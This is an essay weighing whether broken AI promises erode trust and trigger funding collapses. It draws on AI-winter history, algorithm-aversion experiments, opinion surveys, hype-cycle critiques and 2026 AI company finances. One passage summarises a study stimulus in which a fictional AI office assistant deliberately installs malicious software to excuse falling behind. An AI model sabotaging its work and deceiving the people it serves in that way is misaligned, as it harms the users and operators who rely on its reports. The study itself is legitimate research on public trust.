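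| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately quits computing | The results disappointed, but the government funded the project to its end in 1992 |
| Every start-up fails | Most Lisp companies failed, but Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until other firms bought them in the late 1990s |
| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field |
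| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Funding fell sharply but did not stop |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, using terms such as "machine learning" and "decision support" |

The last row makes the length of the winter hard to measure. Senator ends it in the mid-1990s. Haigh estimates that it lasted two decades, partly because by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. Neural network research continued throughout as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes AI in those years as more pluralistic, because loss of faith in the old methods left room for new ones. A count of money spent on projects called AI would miss much of the work that led to today's models.

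### How much hype explains

Premise 3 fits most of this history. Machine translation, the Perceptron, the general problem-solvers of the 1960s and the expert systems all did much less than their promoters had said. But there were exceptions. Harpy met its written target, XCON worked and the Lisp machines ran Lisp, yet sponsors or customers still abandoned them.

The evidence for premise 4 is weaker. After 1966 and 1969, distrust stayed mostly within machine translation and neural networks. In the late 1980s it seems to have reached the whole field, since researchers dropped the name "AI" from proposals and probably wouldn't have done so if it still helped them. But some businesses had begun to drop the name in 1984, at the height of the boom, to keep their managers' expectations under control.

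Premise 5 depends on what funders were thinking, and the most direct evidence is Moravec's memory of what people at DARPA had said. His account is believable, and broken promises must have had some effect on the officials who had funded the research. But a new law, a general budget squeeze, a surplus of translators and cheap workstations each took money away from AI independently of those promises. Broken promises probably made AI easy to cut when money was short, but no one has shown that they would have caused the winters without the other pressures.

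Haigh points out that AI also depended on a few laboratories, costly computers and a handful of government sponsors, because it had produced little that anyone else wanted to buy. This made it unusually vulnerable, and one sceptical official could do great damage. In 1984 Chandrasekaran hoped that AI would develop more like biotechnology, whose companies had not gone bust even though people had thought the field's claims incredible five years earlier.

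Two winters are too few to establish a general rule, and if Haigh is right, there was only one. Even if only half of all AI booms ended in a winter, two booms would both do so a quarter of the time. The two cases are also not independent, because DARPA was the main American sponsor in both. Historians picked these episodes because funding fell, which leaves out any period in which people exaggerated and funding continued.

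Haigh reports that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily during the second winter, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Yet expert systems had the same faults there as in the United States.

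## How a failed promise lowers trust

The AI winters are mixed evidence for premise 4, that disappointment lowers trust in the whole field. Experiments and surveys show more directly how people lose trust in AI and how far the loss spreads, though far more of them cover the general public than funders.

### Four kinds of trust

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a system's answers, the company behind it, researchers or regulators. A lawyer might rely on a chatbot to summarise a contract and believe a university researcher's forecast of what chatbots will do in two years, but suspect the chatbot's company of misusing her files and doubt that the government can regulate any of it.

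The argument depends on funders no longer believing what AI researchers and companies, as a group, say about the future of AI. Trust in the accuracy of their promises matters more than trust in their good intentions, since an investor can think a company is greedy and still expect its product to work. Distrust of a system's answers matters here only if it makes funders doubt the field's next promise. Distrust of regulators may lead to stricter rules, but it gives nobody a reason to think that AI will fail.

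Many people trust some institutions more than others to develop and use AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In advanced economies, 50% of respondents had high confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and use AI "in the best interests of the public", compared with 30% for big technology companies and 26% for their government.

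### How much one failure should count

Suppose a funder classes people who make promises about AI as careful or careless, and expects careful people to keep 70% of their promises and careless people only 20%. A start-up asks for money, and the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that it is careful. The start-up then breaks a promise.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability. Out of 100 such start-ups, 80 are careful, and 24 of those (30%) break their promise. The other 20 are careless, and 16 of those (80%) break theirs. Of the 40 that failed, 24 are careful:

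$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.24}{0.40} = 0.6$$

After a second failure, the same calculation starts from 0.6 and gives 0.18/0.50, or 0.36. The funder's estimate of the chance that the start-up will keep its next promise falls from 60% to 50% after the first failure, and to 38% after the second.

Trust can also recover. If the start-up keeps its next promise after one failure, the probability that it is careful rises from 0.6 to 0.84, above its starting value. Careless claimants rarely keep their promises in this example, so a kept promise is stronger evidence of care than a broken one is of carelessness.

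How far trust falls depends on how often the funder expected careful claimants to keep their promises. If the funder expected them to keep 95%, a single failure would cut the probability that the claimant is careful from 0.8 to 0.2. But in the Huxiu study of AI companies, only about 10% of dated promises came true on time. Suppose a funder who knows this expects careful claimants to keep 12% and careless ones 8%. One failure then lowers the probability only from 0.8 to 0.79, because nearly everyone misses their dates. This may help explain how AI companies could break so many promises without losing their investors.

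### When the failure spreads to others

The funder also gives a second claimant, a laboratory with no failures of its own, a 0.8 probability of being careful. How the start-up's failure affects that probability depends on how the funder thinks the two are connected.

| What the funder believes | Start-up after its failure | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The two have nothing to do with each other | 0.6 | 0.8 |
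| There is an even chance that they share the same standards | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| One of them failed, but the funder doesn't remember which | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Everyone in AI is equally careful or careless | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The laboratory had made the same promise, which also failed | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If a laboratory made the same failed promise, the funder is judging it on its own record. Companies that promised driverless cars by 2020 all lost credibility this way, while a company selling image search had made no such promise. Confusion about who failed does little harm in a large field. With ten claimants instead of two, trust in each would fall only to 0.78.

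Premise 4 holds only if funders believe that everyone in AI is more or less alike. Suppose ten companies each break one promise. A funder who judges them separately ends up with a 0.6 probability that each is careless, while a funder who treats them as a single claimant that failed ten times becomes almost certain that the whole field is careless, and turns away even a laboratory that promised nothing. The second funder would also credit the whole field with each success, so a company that contributed nothing to AI's proofs of famous theorems would gain trust from them too.

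### What happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people react to a good forecasting program that makes errors. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's performance.

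Before the main task, each participant saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

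The effect also appeared in a larger online study, in which 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's errors were about half the size of the participants', but seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it from 3.75 to 3.34. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but they were still among those least likely to choose it.

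Anyone who expected perfection can reasonably lose some confidence after an error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes research in which people expected algorithms to perform almost perfectly, then quickly lost trust in them after even a small error. These people resemble the funder who expected 95% of promises to come true. This suggests that overstated claims could make later errors more damaging by raising people's expectations.

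People who have not yet seen an algorithm fail may trust it more than they trust a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people were more likely to follow the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is consistent with Dietvorst's study, in which participants who had seen no results also had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

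Later research supports the idea that expectations affect trust. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues that lists false expectations among five causes of algorithm aversion. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people's trust in an AI system grew as they watched it perform accurately, but dropped right after they relied on it and it did worse than they would have.

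People may also reject an algorithm that they trust. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model of a worker who can override an algorithm's forecasts. The worker sometimes does so even when the algorithm is more accurate, because someone who always agrees with it has trouble justifying their job. Nobody's job was at stake in Dietvorst's studies, so this motive does not explain their results. But it could lead an official to reject an AI project, in which case the rejection would be poor evidence of lost trust.

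Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that the model was "sophisticated", which is mild praise, and did not vary this description. Their studies show that visible errors lower trust in one system's answers, but not whether exaggeration makes the loss of trust worse. An experiment testing that would have to vary the promise while keeping the errors the same.

### Do people blame all AI for one system's failure?

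*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments on whether people judge a whole group by the behavior of one member. In one, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that either did its work normally or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated the morals of that assistant and of its whole group, meaning all chatbot assistants or all human assistants. The misconduct lowered ratings of the group about as much for people as for chatbots.

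In the other experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs or humans in general. Misconduct by the AI version of Ezal still lowered participants' opinion of all AIs, but misconduct by the human version did not lower their opinion of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

These results support the view that people treat AI as a single claimant, but the fault in the story was sabotage, which is different from a product that does less than its maker promised. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues that are closer to that case. More than 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. A wrong decision by an AI system lowered their opinion of other AI systems more than a wrong decision by an official lowered their opinion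 of other officials. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a similar "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

This is the best evidence for premise 4, but it bears only indirectly on the funding decisions that matter to the argument. Most of these participants read a short invented story, knew nothing else about the systems, and had no money at risk. A venture capitalist or a research agency can look at a company's record before funding it.

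### What surveys show about trust over time

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the answers of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, alongside those from a similar survey in August 2024. The polling company Gallup asks about trust in businesses each May and reports the results in *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's yearly AI Index, includes a 2025 survey of 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. Gillespie and colleagues have data for both 2022 and 2024 in 17 of their countries.

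| Survey | What it asked | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | Not too much or none | 59% in 2024, 59% in 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | Not too much or none | 62% in 2024, 67% in 2026 |
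| Gallup | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | A lot or some | 21% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 27% in 2026 |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data" | Agree | 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024, 48% in 2025 |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Willingness to rely on an AI system's output | At least somewhat willing | 52% in 2022, 43% in 2024 |

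Trust in companies is low but has not collapsed. Pew ran surveys before and after the badly received launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, and the share of people with little or no confidence in companies was the same in both. Gallup's figure fell by four points over a year that included the launch, but remained above its 2023 level. Neither result suggests that the launch did much lasting harm to the industry's reputation.

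The clearest fall is in people's willingness to rely on AI output. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who use AI more have learned more about its limits, which would fit premise 4 if those limits disappointed them. But they did not test this explanation, and users may be more cautious because they are better informed, without having been disappointed.

Opinion can also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% in September to 46% in October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them, although the size of the gap depended on the wording.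 When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it.

### What people hold against AI

The trust questions in these surveys do not cover people's reasons, and none mentions exaggeration. Answers to other questions suggest that most of the worry is about what AI might do to people. In Pew's February survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In Gallup's, 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years. Roser cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

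In Pew's survey, 63% of respondents said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. People disappointed by AI's abilities would be unlikely to complain that it is improving too fast. Gallup also found that the shares of people who thought AI performed worse than humans at driving, giving financial advice and giving medical advice had each fallen by five to seven points since 2023. Americans trusted businesses' use of AI less than in 2025, even though their opinion of what AI can do had risen since 2023.

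Gillespie and colleagues found a similar split across 47 countries. About 65% of people thought AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought them safe, secure and ethical. In their statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was the belief that the law was adequate and that institutions would use AI in the public interest. Its weight was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. The model did not include broken promises. A strong link between trust in AI and confidence in the companies that build it is unsurprising, because the two are so similar.

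There is some evidence that people doubt the ability of AI models. Pew asked the half of American adults who do not use chatbots why they don't, and 45% said distrust of the answers' accuracy was a major reason. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal information (54%) were more common reasons. A YouGov poll (2026) found that most Americans think companies are investing too much in AI, which could reflect disappointment or fear of what the money will produce.

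Overstated claims could lower trust even before any promise fails, because people believe them. Someone who hears that AI will soon do most paid work better than people has good reason to fear for their job and to resent the company building it. A company that kept its promises might then lose more trust than one that broke them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the public does not accept the boldest forecasts. In a survey cited by the AI Index, experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

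### Why use has grown while trust stays low

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them distrust the companies that make it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the question changed slightly. In YouGov's poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least 21% were in both groups. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI, but Gallup found that their trust in businesses' use of it fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

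Trust still affects how much people use AI. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the two, so differences in trust are associated with about a quarter of the variation in use. But people can find a tool useful even if they have a low opinion of its maker. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have negative opinions of AI companies, and that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Those industries have long kept their customers anyway.

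Users can also correct a chatbot's work, which may make its errors easier to forgive. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft email can judge it at once and rewrite any weak parts.

The growth in use therefore counts against any version of premise 4 in which lost trust makes the public stop using AI. It also means that a poll showing low trust in AI companies is a poor sign that a winter is coming. The premise could still hold for funders. Unlike a user, a funder who pays for a model that will not exist for two years cannot test it, and must rely on what the company says and whether it has kept past promises.

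## Whether lost trust would cut off funding today

Premise 5 is that funders who lose trust in AI withdraw their money. Many managers picture this process as the hype cycle, a curve on which belief in a new technology rises sharply, collapses and partly recovers.

### The hype cycle and its record

The consultancy Gartner has published hype cycles since 1995 (Armour, 2017, *More than the Hype*). Each chart places a set of technologies on the same curve of expectations over time. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* lists five phases. The curve starts with an "innovation trigger", which is a public demonstration or announcement. Expectations then climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", rise more gently up a "slope of enlightenment" and level off on a "plateau of productivity".

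The curve combines a burst of excitement that rises and fades within a few years with an S-curve of performance, on which a technology works poorly at first, then improves quickly and finally nears its limit. The trough is the period after the excitement has faded and before the technology works well. Gartner offers the charts to help clients decide whether to adopt a technology early or wait for better evidence of its costs and benefits. According to this model, an AI winter would be a deep but temporary trough.

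Researchers who have compared Gartner's hype cycle with data have criticized it. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they counted news articles and web searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" the approach and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model with measurable quantities. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found "incongruences". They still thought it worth looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries as patterns that some technologies show.

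Few technologies seem to follow the whole curve. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. They included more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared for only one year. Mullany found four that had moved along the curve roughly as drawn: cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. The two results differ tenfold partly because Mullany was checking how well Gartner spotted and followed technologies, while The Economist was looking at what became of them. *Fitting The Hype Cycle to Sharing Economy Innovations* found that Uber and Airbnb each went through two bursts of excitement and two disappointments, rather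 than the one of each that the curve shows.

### A curve without a scale

The vertical axis of a hype cycle has no units, which makes the curve very hard to refute. Any quantity that rises and falls has a peak followed by lower values, so a peak and decline are no evidence for the hype cycle. Only the recovery could fail to happen, and Gartner allows for that with a symbol for technologies it expects to become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

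For example, Gartner's 2025 chart for AI showed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, entering the trough. Over the following year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. The chart's axis measures expectations, not sales, so expectations may well have fallen while sales rose. If so, a technology's position in the trough doesn't show whether investors will withdraw their money, and premise 5 depends on that.

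A testable version of the prediction would specify a quantity, how much it will change and by when. An example would be a prediction that investment in a technology will fall by at least half within three years of its peak and stay that low for two more years. The Huxiu study of 914 AI companies used a similar standard and found that AI as a whole had not had a trough, although several businesses within it had.

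### How promises raise money and then bind people

Some sociologists argue that hype can be useful because expectations are "performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. Harro van Lente set out this idea in the 1990s and summarised it in 2006 with Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*.

In van Lente's account, an engineer first promises that something will be possible. If enough people find the promise plausible, funders put it on their agendas, and rivals start work because they fear being left behind. The promise then becomes a requirement that the engineer and everyone who joined in have to meet.

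Van Lente's best-known example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Each chip maker planned for that pace because it assumed its competitors and suppliers would too, which helped make the forecast come true. A more cautious forecast, that progress would probably continue for some years at an uncertain rate, would have been easier to defend but much less useful for deciding when to build a factory.

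The AI industry has turned some of its promises into contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, because it expects enough demand to use that computing. If the demand does not come, the company will still owe the money. Hans Moravec later recalled a similar trap in the 1970s, when researchers made ever larger promises to DARPA, although DARPA could not sue them for failing to deliver.

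The same researchers borrowed the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that people who build a technology know how uncertain it is, while those most certain about it tend to be users, managers and funders, who depend on it but do not see the work up close. If that holds for AI, funders are especially likely to be shocked if its promises fail.

A shock to confidence need not make funders leave. In 2010 Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard published a study of fuel cells for heating and powering buildings. Newspapers lost interest after early enthusiasm, but companies and research programmes largely carried on because the broader hope for cleaner energy survived. Fuel cells cost far less to develop than frontier AI, so sponsors could afford to be patient.

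### Who pays now

In the 1970s and 1980s, a few government agencies funded most AI research, so one new official at DARPA could do a lot of damage to the field. In 2026 there are more funders, and they react to different things at different speeds.

| Who pays | What would make them pay less | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A better or cheaper rival, or a tool that saves them nothing | Days for a subscription, a year or more for a contract |
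| Large technology companies | Weak demand for computing, falling profits elsewhere, or obstacles to building | Several quarters, because they order chips and buildings well ahead |
| Lenders | Doubt that the borrower can repay | Hours for the price of new loans, years for money already lent |
| Shareholders and venture investors | Almost any news about future profits | Minutes for a share price, months for the next funding round |
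| Government research agencies | Budgets, elections and rivalry with other countries | A year or more |
| Donors | A fall in the value of their own shares | Months |

Losing trust in promises about the future would most affect funding from shareholders, venture investors and lenders. Customers care mainly about what a model does now. Their payments are also the only funding a company does not have to repay or exchange for a share of future profits, but AI companies had few customers in the 1980s.

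A fall in share prices hurts shareholders at once but takes no money out of the company. The company suffers only when it wants to sell new shares, borrow, or pay its staff in stock. A profitable company can wait for years before raising money, but one that spends more than it earns has to go back to investors, who know when it will need the money.

The payers also depend on one another, so having several of them offers less protection than the table suggests. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, has invested in companies that buy them. Specialist data-centre companies such as CoreWeave borrow heavily to build for AI developers, whose ability to pay depends on their own investors. Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, notes in *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) that three customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue. If one of these companies ran short of money, several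 others would be affected within months.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its finances in the autumn of 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. The table's Anthropic figures come from the filing, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its OpenAI figures come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

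| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter | About $50 billion a year, at the rate of late November |
| Growth | 47% over the previous quarter, after 144% | About 50% over the previous quarter, then none for two months |
| Operating loss in the third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion on 30 September, including a credit line | About $130 billion |

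The revenue figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's is an annualised rate, meaning revenue from a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. A rate of $50 billion means roughly $4.2 billion a month. Annualising Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives $68 billion, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its rate.

Much of Anthropic's reported loss arose because investors valued the company more highly. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. Of that loss, $94 billion was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares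 it might have to hand over, and that increase counts as a loss in its accounts.

The operating loss is a better guide to the business. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity it had bought at short notice and at high prices. The third quarter's costs also included $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without stock-based pay and those charges, the company made a profit of about 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

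The commitments are much larger than the losses. The $895 billion committed equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion is due within 12 months, and the company could pay that with money it already has. The later payments depend on growth, which has slowed.

OpenAI's position is tighter. Forlini cites a forecast that the company will use up $45 billion this year, and at that rate $130 billion would last just under three years. It was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation. Its revenue rate was about 20% below its own target. Forlini names the poor reception of GPT-6.2 as one cause, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending.

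This is the closest thing to premise 5 in the accounts of 2026, since a product disappointed people and investors hesitated. But much of the money stayed in the field, and customers who preferred a rival's model had not lost faith in AI. In the same weeks, Google's new model was gaining market share, the annual rate of OpenAI's sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter, and Anthropic had just completed the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history.

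### The sell-off of November 2026

Investors did take fright that autumn. The trigger was the vote on 3 November, when Americans backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict new data centres. Two days later the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down 5.2% by midday, its worst fall since April 2025. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who expected that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States would never be built. Ives, usually an optimist, now thought the growth of technology companies' spending would peak in 2027, a year or two earlier than he had expected. He still expected the spending itself to easily exceed $1 trillion that year.

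Lenders reacted too. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. The article also lists worries about returns on AI spending, so doubts about AI's value played some part.

Causes other than lost trust explain most of this, however. The voters who opposed data centres were objecting to the buildings. Even an investor who was certain that AI would do everything promised would have sold shares in a chip maker whose customers could no longer build data centres to house the chips.

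August 2025 is a better test of whether disbelief alone drives investors away. Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, describes how bad news accumulated that month. OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5, the MIT report on failed company pilots was widely reported, and Sam Altman remarked of bubbles that "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth". Investors still kept funding AI. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion in June, largely for AI. Either investors had never believed the grandest claims, or they had expected some to fail and allowed for it.

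### Those who expect a collapse

Gary Marcus, who predicted in 2018 that driverless cars would disappoint, has been warning about the finances of generative AI since August 2023. His first article, *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, compared the industry's revenue, rumoured to be a few hundred million dollars, with valuations that assumed markets worth trillions. He acknowledged that revenue could grow a thousandfold but doubted it would. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $118 billion a year, so revenue had grown several hundredfold, which is closer to the growth he doubted than to the failure he feared.

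Marcus's economic argument would hold even if revenue grew. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he argues that all the developers use similar methods on similar data, so none of them can stay ahead for long. They therefore have to compete on price while training costs keep rising, and they never make a profit. Anthropic's $600 million reduction is evidence for his 2023 prediction of price wars, but he concedes that high valuations lasted "a lot longer than I expected".

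In another post, Marcus gives disbelief a larger role. He argues that language models are unreliable because of how they work, and that this limits what people will pay for them. He says the industry presented the faults as temporary bugs, and that once people recognise they are permanent, "the whole thing will begin to unwind". This closely matches premise 5. In the November article, he treats the economics as the reason for a collapse and a change in investors' psychology as what determines when it happens.

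But Marcus thought two other events had finally set it off: the vote against data centres and Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive, which Marcus expected to end the company's habit of financing its own customers. On 16 November, in *Game over, man?*, he wrote that the bubble looked to have popped and wondered whether Anthropic could still go public three days later.

Lost trust could cut off funding today, though Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares, offered at $83, ended the day at just over $97, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. By 4 December they were 45% above the offer price, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion.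 Marcus had been right that Anthropic would have to settle for about $1.5 trillion at the offer, and he was right about some of the other companies. Nvidia fell another 8% on 4 December and CoreWeave fell 12%, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue.

Ed Zitron bases his case on how much the industry would have to borrow. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, published in June, he argues that it needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and Huang's statement that each gigawatt costs $80–100 billion. These figures imply a total cost of $15–19 trillion, more than the $9.5–15 trillion Zitron states. Either total would require far more borrowing than the $250 billion a year he estimates lenders now provide.

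The total is very sensitive to both inputs. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which is sceptical of the boom, cites JPMorgan's projection of 122 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030 at a cost of $5–7 trillion, or roughly $40–57 billion per gigawatt. Developers never build many of the data centres they announce, and those need no loans. But JPMorgan thought that while large technology companies' cash and high-quality bonds could cover the $700 billion needed in 2026, the $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 would be more than those sources can currently supply.

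For Zitron, then, "hype, deceit and mythology" brought the money in, and the cost of the debt will stop it. His later article, *Hyperscale Normalization* (Zitron, 2026), gives a reason to doubt premise 5. It complains that failure has no consequences in finance. Adam Neumann raised another $350 million after WeWork, the office company he founded, fell from a valuation of $47 billion, and venture funds that barely return their investors' money still raise billions. If Zitron is right, broken promises do not drive funders away, and funding would not collapse until somebody could not pay a bill.

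### Those who expect the spending to go on

Not all the optimists believe the companies' claims either. Ives's forecast of more than $1 trillion in 2027 depends on technology companies still wanting computing capacity and being allowed to build it. Altman has called investors overexcited while raising money from them. Benjamin Todd, who tallied forecasts and found that most people had expected too little of AI, bases his optimism on measured trends in ability and revenue.

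The strongest reason to think funding would survive a loss of trust is that customers are already paying for AI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue nearly covered all its operating expenses, including research, in a year when it was expanding as fast as it could get computers. No AI company in 1987 was in that position. The main weakness of this argument is that customers might be paying for experiments. A company that has told its staff to use AI as much as possible will buy a lot of it for a year or two whether or not it helps, and may then reconsider the expense.

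The two sides therefore disagree mostly about costs, prices and growth. Marcus and Ives could agree on how good GPT-6.2 is and still disagree about CoreWeave's debts. In this argument, lost trust could turn a financial problem into a crisis by making lenders ask for their money sooner.

### Why a crash is different from a winter

A crash is a fall in the price of shares and other assets that can happen in a day, whereas an AI winter reduces research funding for years. Internet technology continued to spread after the dot-com crash of 2000.

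From March 2000 to October 2002 the Nasdaq lost 78% of its value, and it did not regain its peak until 2015. US venture capital investment fell from over $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Amazon's shares lost more than 90%. From 2000 to 2003, American online retail sales roughly doubled, and the share of adults who used the internet rose from about half to about 60%. The cable companies that had laid too much optical fibre went bankrupt, but their fibre stayed in the ground and made the internet cheaper over the next decade.

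The dot-com crash had little effect on public research funding. The National Science Foundation's budget grew from about $3.9 billion in 2000 to $5.3 billion in 2003. DARPA cut its spending on computer science in universities from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, but it did so because it wanted more secret work with quicker results. Students were more easily scared off, and the number starting computer science degrees at American research universities halved between 2000 and 2007.

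The internet had a crash without a winter, although founders struggled to raise money in 2002. The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that this pattern is normal. In five waves of technology since the 1770s, including canals and railways, she found a frenzy of investment and a crash about halfway through, after which the technology spread to the whole economy.

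A crash would be somewhat more likely to lead to a winter in AI than it was for the early internet, because private companies do most of the leading AI research. Governments had paid for the basic research behind the internet long before the boom. OpenAI pays for much of its work with investors' money. If it could not raise more, it would have to shrink, and training new models is one of its largest costs. For a crash to become a winter, though, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have large profits from other businesses, would also have to stop investing in AI, and customers would have to stop paying for existing models. Governments would have to do nothing while a rival country caught up, and in the 1980s fear of Japan was enough to make them spend.

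Chips also lose value much faster than optical fibre. A data centre that stands idle for five years after a crash would be full of obsolete processors, so less would be left over for the next boom.

### What a crash would do to university and safety research

University researchers depend mainly on public grants, which respond slowly to the stock market. A crash would affect them through lower tax revenue, fewer donations and the end of industry fellowships. It could also help them, because computing time would become cheaper and people who had left for salaries that no university could match might come back. After the 2000 crash, the shortage was of students, which affected the supply of researchers years later.

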